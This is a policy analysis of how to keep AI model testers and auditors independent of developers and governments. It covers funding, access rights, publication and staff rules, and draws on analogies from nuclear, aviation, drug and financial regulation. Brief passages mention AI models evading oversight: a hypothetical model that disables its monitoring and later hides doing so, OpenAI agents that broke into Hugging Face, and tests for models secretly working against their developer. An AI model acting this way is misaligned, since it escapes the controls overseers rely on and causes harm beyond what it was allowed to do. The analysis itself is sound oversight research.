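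The blueprint OpenAI published on 2 June supports the November story. In it, OpenAI asked Congress to make the centre permanent and fund it well enough to evaluate frontier models. It also asked for special hiring powers, competitive pay and access to classified computers. The mandatory evaluations would begin only once the centre was ready. Sam Altman took the request for money to Congress that week, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026).

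As that headline suggests, Altman was also lobbying against a requirement for government approval. OpenAI repeated both positions in a newsletter, *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority*, which said the goal was not "a regulator that approves or blocks deployments". So Stosz was right if by oversight he meant the power to stop a release. He may also have been thinking of that month's promises by Anthropic and OpenAI, which were about private evaluators. But his remark was wrong as a general statement about what companies had asked for. In June OpenAI had asked for compulsory testing by the centre, and in September it again called for evaluations before release, as *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported. Google had also called for audits overseen by the government, according to *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim).

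OpenAI had a commercial reason to support the centre. The June order gave more power over testing to security agencies, and analysts told the Wall Street Journal that companies might fear delays if those agencies judged their models risky. A well-funded civilian tester that can't block anything would suit OpenAI much better. It might also suit the public better than secret testing by the NSA.

If the centre's budget grows because OpenAI lobbied for it, the centre's managers have a reason to keep OpenAI happy before the next budget. A budget that Congress fixed for several years would weaken this incentive.

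### Separating testing from rule-making and promotion

Because the Commerce Department is also responsible for promoting American business, some members of the House science committee have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer. The AI Security and Innovation Act would only order a study of moving the centre out of NIST, possibly making it a separate agency within Commerce.

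Each of these departments has its own interests. The Department of Energy has supercomputing agreements with AI companies. The Department of War buys AI and has spent much of the year fighting Anthropic in court. A separate agency within Commerce would have more control over its own work but would still answer to the same secretary.

OpenAI wants the centre's director to report directly to the Commerce Secretary or another Cabinet member. This would give the centre's findings more weight, but it would also bring its director closer to a politician whose job is to promote the industry. Under the blueprint, the centre would also write standards, certify private assessors and give grants to some of them. A centre with all these roles might be slow to admit that a standard it wrote doesn't work, or that an assessor it funded is incompetent.

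The Federation of American Scientists objected to letting the NSA's director both set and apply the secret threshold for covered models, and it proposes dividing the work. The Department of War would bring in federally funded research centres, non-profit laboratories such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory that work mainly for the government, to assess the evaluation standards. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, and NIST would separately publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

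The laboratories don't depend on money from developers, because their contracts restrict outside work. The federation thinks the added cost and delay would be manageable, since the laboratories already have secure buildings and suitable staff. But they do depend on their sponsor, the Department of War, so the federation's plan protects testing from developers better than from the government. If the department wanted an unfavourable finding about a company it was in litigation with, a laboratory would have as much reason to please the department as a private evaluator has to please a client.

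### A legal right of access

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. The Commission can do this if the documents it has received are not enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the law. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks (those serious enough to affect the EU as a whole), particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

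The procedure has several steps:

1. The Commission's AI Office consults a board of representatives from the member states.
2. It may talk to the developer about the model's internal testing and safeguards.
3. The Commission sends a request that gives its legal basis and reasons, sets a deadline, and states the possible fine.
4. The developer provides access, which can include the source code. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

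A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start imposing these fines, so there has been little time to see how well the threat works.

A legal right to evaluate models, like the one Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission, would stop a developer from punishing a tester by withholding its next model. But it is poorly suited to early access, because the Act's duties mostly apply to models that a company puts on the European market. The Commission also enforces the Act and promotes European AI, so Article 92 does not separate testing from those other roles.

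An American version would need to cover models before release. OpenAI's proposal for mandatory evaluation would do this, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A Markup* points out that it would bind companies only as far as the centre could keep up with its deadlines. The law would also have to specify which version of a model testers get and how much computing power.

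Access required by law has drawbacks for developers, mainly the risk that someone steals or leaks an unreleased model. Engineers might also volunteer less to an agency that can use what they tell it against them. And a British law of this kind might not have helped UK AISI in September, when the White House asked American companies to keep their models from the institute. The companies would have had to choose between obeying the law and doing what the White House asked.

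### Publication and records of contact

The Associated Press story compares AI testing with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. It buys many of those cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't punish the agency for a bad score by refusing to supply the next car. AI testers can buy access to a model in this way only after its release.

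OpenAI's blueprint would make developers disclose what the centre found and how they responded. That is better than no disclosure, but the company would still be describing its own test results, as Anthropic did when it paraphrased the centre's opinion of Fable's safeguards. A law could instead require the centre to publish its own report within, say, 30 days of a model's release. The developer would get a few days to correct factual errors and point out dangerous details. If the centre kept part of a report secret, it would have to say so and give a general reason.

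This duty would protect testers from ministers as well as companies, because an official who wanted to suppress a report would have to break the law or persuade Congress to change it. Transformer's account of the House bills mentions no such duty. The main drawback is that even a careful report can show attackers which kinds of attack are worth trying.

The government's recent record suggests voluntary openness wouldn't last. Within a week of announcing its May testing agreements, the Commerce Department removed the details from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's sources said the White House had ordered the removal while it finished the executive order.

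Freedom of information law hasn't solved the problem either. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the secret testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. Cairncross's office then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A law requiring agencies to publish each access agreement when they sign it would at least spare outsiders from suing for it, although the government might still black out parts.

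Contact logs would show who tried to influence a test. In most open proceedings at the Federal Communications Commission, for example, anyone who privately lobbies the commission must file a summary, usually within two business days, and the commission makes it public. There seems to be no published proposal to apply such a rule to CAISI.

Testers may talk to a developer's engineers several times a day, and nobody would read a log of every question about a software error. A logging rule could be limited to conversations about a report's conclusions, its release date, or what the law should be, but it should also cover calls from the White House. Having to sign a summary would probably make companies and officials more careful, though it couldn't stop them from applying pressure.

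### Rules for staff

Federal ethics law already covers some of the testers' conflicts of interest. Officials may not work on matters that affect their own finances, and they must step aside from matters involving a company once they start negotiating for a job there. For a year after joining the government, they should normally stay out of matters in which a former employer is a party, unless the agency allows it. Officials who sell shares to meet ethics rules can often postpone the tax on their gains.

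The law restricts testers less once they leave the centre. They are permanently barred from representing a company before the government on a specific matter they personally worked on, and senior officials can't lobby their old agency for a year. But a tester could immediately join the developer whose models she had been testing, as long as she advised her new colleagues internally and didn't disclose any secrets she had learned.

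A cooling-off period would stop a researcher who leaves the government's testing centre from joining an AI developer for a set time. A one-year ban would make an implicit promise of a job less valuable, because much of what she knew about the centre's current tests would be out of date and the company might no longer need her. If she earned $190,000 at the centre and a developer would pay her $600,000, the ban could also cost her $410,000, and good researchers might refuse to join the centre. The government could pay part of her salary during the ban, as some banks do when they keep departing staff away from competitors.

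OpenAI's blueprint would make it easier for people to move back and forth between AI developers and government. It recommends "temporary tours of duty" in government for researchers and engineers, and its section on hiring does not mention a cooling-off period. These tours could bring in people CAISSI couldn't otherwise afford, but someone who expects to return to a developer in a year has a strong reason not to upset that company. No one seems to have published a proposal for a special cooling-off rule at the centre.

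The problem extends to experts outside government. Hashim notes that several economists and philosophers who study AI joined developers in 2026, and that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the usual pay of an American professor in such fields. He compares these moves to the revolving door. A ban on testers joining developers would not prevent them, and if testers were the only independent experts left, their independence would matter even more.

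### What the companies could do

Most published proposals concern safeguards on the government's side, and no frontier developer appears to have published a rule that separates its lobbyists from the staff who deal with government testers. A 2003 settlement with investment banks offers a model for such a rule. Ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that their analysts had recommended shares to please the firms' banking clients. The settlement also required the firms to stop bankers from influencing analysts' pay and to limit private conversations between the two groups.

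A developer could do the same by giving one manager control over which version of a model testers get, how much computing power they can use, and which documents they see. Nobody in the policy team could set the manager's pay or read unpublished test results. This would make it harder to use a favourable draft report in a meeting with a senator, or to hold back a model while a bill was pending. The company would lose some coordination, and its lobbyists might make technical mistakes that a call to the testing team would have prevented.

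The separation would not extend to the chief executive, who oversees both advocacy and testing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally lobbied Congress about testing and also has authority over the company's releases. A board committee could make the final decisions about government access instead, though its members would still have a duty to the company.

Companies could also keep one public record of their lobbying and testing. Outsiders now have to combine lobbying reports with what the company chooses to publish about its models. OpenAI took a small step in June when it put its policy positions on one page. A fuller record, which no developer seems to keep, would list which government bodies had access to each major model, on what dates and to which version, alongside the bills and rules the company was lobbying on at the time. Researchers could then check whether access shrank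 when a bill went badly for the company. The company could publish each entry after the model's release, since the dates could reveal launch plans.

No developer seems to have promised not to make government access to its models depend on policy. OpenAI came close to doing the opposite in a 2025 letter to California, when it used its federal testing agreement to seek relief from state law. A useful promise would be specific. For example, a company might commit to give the centre every model above a certain capability at least 30 days before release, whatever Congress was considering, and to publish its reasons if it failed to do so. Publishing the reasons matters because a company can always find a respectable excuse, such as security. Even a specific promise would be hard to enforce, so it would supplement a legal right of access rather than replace it.

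### Nuclear power and offshore drilling

The United States has twice split up an agency that both promoted and regulated an industry. One was the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to encourage civilian nuclear power and keep it safe. In the mid-1960s its experts updated an old estimate of the damage from a severe reactor accident and found that the damage could be much worse than they had thought. The commission did not publish the update and released the papers only in 1973.

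In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate body that later became part of the Department of Energy. The safety regulator no longer had to promote nuclear power, but complaints about its independence continued. Barack Obama called it a captive of the industry when he was running for president in 2007. Politicians also kept influence over it. In 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission so that its work would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power, and in June 2025 Donald Trump dismissed one of its commissioners.

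The Minerals Management Service leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, and inspected the rigs. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and killed 11 workers, and a month later the government announced plans to break up the agency. Between 2010 and 2011, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar moved leasing, revenue collection and safety into three separate offices, so safety inspectors no longer worked for people whose success depended on leasing more of the seabed.

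In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the new safety bureau had made limited progress in fixing long-standing problems with its investigations and enforcement. All three offices still answered to the Interior Secretary, who could reorganise them again without a new law.

Moving the AI centre out of Commerce would probably have similar results. It would deal with one real conflict, but the new agency would still need skilled staff and some protection from the president. The offshore case also supports strict staff rules, because reorganisation alone would not have prevented every conflict. An inspector general found in 2010 that one inspector had carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there.

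### Drug-review fees

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products. The fees let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return it agreed to meet deadlines. According to the Government Accountability Office, the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. Fees now pay for roughly two thirds of the FDA's drug review work.

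A company owes its fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it can't take its application to a more lenient agency, so the fees threaten individual decisions less than they may seem to. They give the industry a more general influence, because it negotiates new performance goals with the agency every five years before Congress renews the fees. Companies therefore help decide what counts as good work by their regulator.

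Deadlines may also lead reviewers to miss safety problems. A 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely than drugs approved at other times to run into serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data and the analysis, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the worry is reasonable for AI, where testers may have only 30 days.

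When the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market, so a drug company gains from a well-staffed FDA. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model even if the government testing centre missed its deadline, so the developer could gain from a centre with too few staff to finish testing on time.

Fees could give the AI centre a more reliable income. Five large developers paying $20 million each would provide the $100 million in the Great American AI Act, and each payment would be 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion a year. Congress should charge every developer above a certain size, rather than charging per test, so that the centre doesn't lose money when a company withholds a model. It should also keep the companies out of negotiations over how the centre tests.

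### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft manufacturers do much of the work of certifying their own planes. It authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf, while the manufacturer continues to pay them. The arrangement saves money and uses people who know the aircraft well.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down automatically. Boeing first described it to the FAA as a system for rare, high-speed conditions. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail's stabiliser about four times as far, but some FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it. In 2018 and 2019, MCAS acted on faulty sensor readings and contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the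 FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots would need.

A House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing and that the Boeing employees authorised to act for the agency had conflicts of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of these employees reported undue pressure. Congress responded by giving the FAA more say over who could hold these jobs, banning managers from interfering with their work, and requiring manufacturers to disclose important changes to safety systems.

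AI models also change between early testing and release. A government tester that approved the safeguards on one version might never learn that the company had weakened them in the next, so any access agreement should require developers to report major changes and let testers repeat their tests. The House committee's findings are a reason to be careful about letting a developer's employees test its models on the government's behalf, however expert they are.

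### Whether distance costs expertise

The FAA relied on Boeing partly because it had too few experts. Government AI testers could face the same shortage if the rules separating them from the companies are too strict. Dickinson cites earlier legal scholarship on new technologies in general, which found that agencies lack the expertise and resources to regulate them comprehensively and must turn to industry experts. The people who best understand how a frontier model might hide a dangerous ability have often built such models, so strict rules on shares, past employers and future jobs would exclude many of them.

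The centre has benefited from hiring such people. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who previously led OpenAI's work on alignment (making models do what people intend). Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. A rule barring anyone who had worked for a developer in the past ten years might make the centre look more independent but leave it unable to tell when a company was misleading it.

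UK AISI's unflattering reports suggest that a tester can work closely with companies and still criticise them. Transformer noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their mid-2026 models listed multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American centre. The companies wrote those reports, so they may have left out some of the centre's findings, perhaps at its request. UK AISI also has more than three times the centre's staff, which is a simpler explanation for the difference than how close each body is to the industry.

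Testers need to talk to a developer's engineers, and most of these safeguards would let them. A tester can ask an engineer how a model was trained without owning shares in the company, relying on it for her budget, or needing its permission to publish. Cooling-off periods are the safeguard most at odds with the need for expertise, because they make the job less attractive to the people the centre needs. If Congress had to relax a safeguard to recruit them, it could shorten the cooling-off period and keep the duty to publish, since other experts can check a published test for signs that the tester was lenient toward a future employer.

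## Independent auditors: who chooses them, who pays them and who decides what is published

Publishing a test lets outsiders look for signs of leniency, but the US government's testing centre is small and exposed to White House pressure. Many lawmakers and researchers want private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to do more of the testing. A government licenses or designates an IVO to check AI systems against stated criteria. An IVO can pay salaries closer to the industry's, and the White House can't remove its director within days of her appointment.

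Moving audits out of government can also recreate the conflict of interest. Suppose a developer can choose among three auditors, two known for blunt reports and one for tactful ones. The developer hires the tactful one, pays its bill, reads the draft and asks for changes. The public can then end up with a report that suits the developer, even if nobody lies. Kalkar and colleagues similarly say that frontier developers today largely decide who tests their models, who pays and what the public learns.

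### What independence means

An auditor's independence depends mainly on who controls her appointment, her pay, her report and her access to what she examines. A developer that controls just one of these can undermine the audit. Even if a regulator appoints her, a charity pays her and she can publish what she likes, the developer can still protect itself by showing her only its safest model.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent if evaluators use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computing power or model access. Evaluators must also be able to repeat their tests and continue the work over time.

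The team applied this definition to 12 African evaluation projects and to joint tests by ten members of an international network of AI safety institutes. Evaluators who designed a test but relied on others for the resources to run it had at most partial independence. The sample is small, and the finding partly reflects the definition, which treats such reliance as a weakness. But it is a useful warning about auditors who can choose their own tests but must ask the developer for the means to run them.

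### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to choose and pay auditors comes from Gujarat, in western India. The state required many industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors themselves.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 plants and left about half of them under the old rules. For the others, they made several changes at once:

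- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee.
- Separate technicians revisited a random sample of plants soon after the auditor and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the technicians'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants were breaking the limit on particulates (soot and dust), while the repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit.

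The plants' pollution then fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the problem was more how the plants hired and paid them than their characters or skills. But the researchers made their changes together, so nobody can tell how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements.

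The main lesson for AI is that auditors' honesty isn't enough if the companies that hire them can punish them for it. Repeat checks should also work for AI audits. If a second team reran a random tenth of an auditor's tests, an auditor who had softened five results would have about a 41% chance of having at least one of them rerun (1 − 0.9⁵).

Other parts of the Gujarat system would be harder to copy. A chimney's emissions can be measured against a legal limit, but experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model would deceive its users. Random assignment is also less effective when there are only a handful of qualified auditors, all of whom know the developers. Plants cut their pollution partly because the regulator could punish them. American officials have no general power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, so more truthful audits might change developers' behavior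 less.

### Company accounts and credit ratings

Financial auditing was reformed in a similar way, but the reform did not change who pays. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. A harsh audit would have put both fees at risk. Enron collapsed in late 2001 in an accounting scandal, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next year.

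The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Independent directors, rather than managers, must hire the auditor and set its fee. The partner leading the audit must hand over to another partner after five years. A firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work and is funded by a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers.

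In 2023 the board's inspectors still found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits examined. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the share for all audits is probably lower. These failures came to light because the board checks auditors' work. AI auditors have no such inspector, so the outside auditors and board committees promised in the White House Accord would copy only part of the financial system.

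Kalkar and colleagues apply the rule on other services to AI, arguing that an IVO should not sell advice or repairs to a developer it evaluates. An auditor who had helped fix a model's safeguards would be evaluating her own work.

Credit ratings show what can happen when customers shop around. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate packages of mortgages, and a bank that didn't get the top rating, AAA, from one agency could try another. Investors relied on ratings that turned out to be far too high.

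An older change in who paid credit rating agencies gives cleaner evidence that payment matters. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Moody's ratings were higher on average, but the difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's also started charging issuers. The timing suggests that the agencies' judgements followed their customers' interests, although the higher ratings could have been the more accurate ones.

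In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board choose which credit rating agency would be the first to rate each complex security. The final law only ordered a study of the idea, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the system. A similar proposal for AI would probably meet resistance from the companies that would lose their choice of auditor.

### How a pooled fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues propose taking that choice away from developers while still making them pay. The law would require developers to pay evaluation fees into a fund in advance, on a sliding scale. For example, if the fund needed $60 million and fees depended only on revenue, three developers with revenues of $50 billion, $8 billion and $2 billion would pay $50 million, $8 million and $2 million. The actual fees would also depend on how complex each evaluation was. Businesses that use AI would contribute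 as the system grew to cover them.

A fund administrator would hold the money. The administrator would be part of the body that designates and oversees IVOs but would be governed separately, and a publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests, incident response and second opinions. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto spending from the reserve, so it could pay for the kind of checks that seem to have mattered in Gujarat.

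The administrator would assign each evaluation by inviting IVOs to submit plans that set out the question, methods and access needed. A committee with fixed terms and recusal rules would first reject inadequate plans, then compare the costs of the rest. It could also rotate work among qualified IVOs. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or a gap in its qualifications, but couldn't choose the replacement.

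The IVO would be paid for completing stages of the work, whatever it found. It wouldn't earn more for finding more failures, since that would give it a reason to exaggerate.

If a developer refused to hand over training records, it would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. If the developer disputed a finding, a panel of other IVOs would review the evidence, and any remaining disagreement would stay in the record. An IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding information.

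People would see different amounts of the result:

| Who | What they would see |
|---|---|
| The developer and the oversight body | The full report |
| A regulator or court, if the developer has to fix something | The full report |
| Bodies settling a dispute | The parts that bear on it |
| Businesses using the model | Findings about their own use of it |
| Standards bodies and policymakers | Anonymous results combined from many evaluations |
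| The public | Similar combined results, and a statement of each evaluation's scope, outcome and limits |
| The fund administrator | No findings |

Keeping findings from the administrator is sensible, because it can't reward an IVO for a convenient result it hasn't seen. The limits on publication are harder to accept, because independent experts would get only the short public statement. They would struggle to notice a lenient evaluation, and the public would depend heavily on the oversight body.

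That body would decide which organizations qualified as IVOs, review their work and house the fund that paid them. If the White House controlled it, IVOs might worry about pleasing the White House instead of developers. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it need not be part of government, although a private body would need some other source of authority.

A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, through a trust that started with $130 million over six years. The trust holds the members' contracts, so Meta can't simply dismiss one. But the board still needs Meta to put more money into the trust.

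Most of the institutions in the proposal don't exist yet, and building them could take years. The people who wrote it work in AI evaluation, a field that would gain from compulsory fees. That is a reason to examine the costs closely, though the plan would give developers much less influence over evaluators.

### What auditors recommend for themselves

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, using standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and imposing cooling-off periods on people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditors. It does not settle on a new way to pay auditors, but calls for urgent work on payment models that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

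Disclosure is the easiest of these to adopt, but it only warns readers. A reader who learns that a developer provides 40% of an auditor's income still can't tell whether the money changed the report. Standard terms would do more, because a developer would gain less from switching auditors if every auditor demanded the same access and right to publish.

Brundage and colleagues also grade audits on a four-level scale by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest level, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet technically possible, so even a well-paid, independent auditor would have to trust the developer on some points.

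AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. In Adan and colleagues' summary, evaluators need enough model access, computing power and time, and must control the scope, methods and presentation of their work. They should at least be able to put any question to the model, and ideally see its internal workings.

According to Kalkar and colleagues, AEF-1 would keep people off an evaluation if they or a close family member directly hold shares in the developer. Brundage and colleagues' cooling-off periods would also cover jobs held shortly before or after an evaluation. Neither measure helps if the evaluator's organisation needs the developer's next contract to survive, so the payment model matters more than either.

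People from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three research organisations that test frontier models, helped to write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and staff at some of them also helped to write AEF-1. Their experience makes the advice better informed, but they also have an interest in rules that create demand for their work, much as developers have an interest in the safety laws they help to draft.

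### What the laws require

American lawmakers have mostly concentrated on who may call themselves an independent evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues list the enacted laws and the main bills, including these:

| Measure | Must developers undergo evaluation? | Who approves evaluators? | Main condition or incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California (enacted 2026) | No | State Government Operations Agency | IVOs must show expertise, independence and documented methods |
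| AB 1405, California (enacted 2026) | No | The state keeps a register | AI auditors must register by 2029 |
| SB 315, Illinois (enacted 2026) | Yes, every year from 2028 | Not specified | Auditors must be competent and financially independent |
| HB 5222, Connecticut (enacted 2026) | No, it is a pilot | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs | Developers may use verification as evidence in civil cases |
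| FRONTIER AI Act, federal (introduced 2026) | Yes, every six months | Commerce Department | The government testing centre would develop evaluation methods |

SB 813 is voluntary for developers, so a company confident in its model could ask a designated IVO for a favourable report to show customers and insurers, while a company with something to hide could choose not to be assessed. Customers might eventually treat the lack of a report as a bad sign, but only if enough competitors had one.

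Connecticut gives developers a better reason to take part, because verification could help them defend against a lawsuit. This incentive could also encourage them to look for the most lenient of the five IVOs. The state sets the risk standards, which should make this harder, provided someone checks that the IVOs apply them consistently.

Illinois comes closest to dealing with payment, but "financially independent" could mean several things. A strict reading would rule out any auditor the developer pays. A looser one might let the developer choose and pay its own auditor, as long as the auditor held no shares in the developer and had plenty of other clients.

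Licensing under the FRONTIER AI Act could remove incompetent or dishonest IVOs, but a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed one. As Kalkar and colleagues describe them, none of these measures creates a common fund or has a neutral body assign the evaluator.

The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, would have the government's testing centre license IVOs and would protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Without that protection, small evaluators might not be able to afford insurance. But people harmed by a careless IVO would have little legal recourse, so the centre would have to supervise IVOs well.

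### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators have almost as much access as employees, so they can follow a model through training instead of seeing it only just before release. They might notice, for instance, that an early version tried to switch off its monitoring and that a later one still did so but had learned to hide it.

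Anthropic then arranged for the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice, as Kalkar and colleagues report. Accenture has plenty of staff and long experience with confidential information, but it also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to help businesses adopt Claude. A rule like the one for financial auditors might disqualify a firm with that much other business at stake. Anthropic said in October that evaluators would get "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", but that wording does not specify who decides how much access is enough.

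On 22 September, OpenAI named four areas for safety assessment and seven principles, one of which gives developers time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could use the next day, but less sense for a finding that a company ignored its own safety policy, because publishing such a finding doesn't help an attacker. A rule could allow delays only for flaws that attackers could use, and set a maximum length.

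### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI chose all four, and its protocols cover conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. The assessments differ a good deal:

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer; six people for four months | Selected models, training data and records, and staff whom OpenAI selects |
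| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring later | Saved versions of the model, test results and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work; six weeks on site | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", without a detailed definition |

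Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. A developer that wanted flattering assessments probably wouldn't have picked METR, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Still, OpenAI can decide whom to invite back after this first phase, so an assessor that wants to return has some reason to be careful about criticizing the company.

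**Payment.** Coverage of the agreements dealt much more with access than with money. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no compensation for its assessments, though companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and free use of their models. METR also uses the models for its own research and engineering, so losing access would affect more than a single evaluation. Adan and colleagues treat credits from a provider as only partial control over resources, which seems to describe METR's position.

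Goodfire has a different problem, because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to debug and improve models. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a sign of independence, but Goodfire is better described as a supplier than as an auditor, because it helps to improve OpenAI's training and OpenAI reportedly once hoped to own it.

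Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) lists limits on the access that OpenAI offers assessors. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. In many cases it also approves each member of the assessor's team. The magazine has an interest of its own because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article draws the main restrictions from the assessors' and OpenAI's statements.

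METR had proposed a broader assessment in October, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this one would be less extensive. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, which gives it real control over method. But it had to agree on the boundaries with OpenAI first, and a serious problem might lie in another run.

Lack of time can limit an assessment as much as secrecy does. When METR staff and another researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had two days on site at first and six in total. There was too much for them to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had much worse judgement than human researchers. Apollo's four months should allow a more careful assessment.

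Critics have focused on contact with employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Head Topics' repost of an NPR report. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which may deter employees who are worried about their jobs.

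OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Opening every Slack channel would expose private conversations and legal advice. A reasonable compromise would be to let assessors choose interviewees from a staff list and record every refusal. Assessors would also need a confidential way to hear from employees.

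Apollo has disclosed the most detailed terms on publication. It will release two reports covering its methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Stricter rules apply to information from conversations with employees. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week in October. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

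Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the assessor's right to explain its working conditions an essential part of the pilot. This is a good safeguard because a developer that blocks a finding can't pretend that the assessor found nothing. But readers may not be able to tell whether the refusal hides a serious failure or protects an ordinary trade secret.

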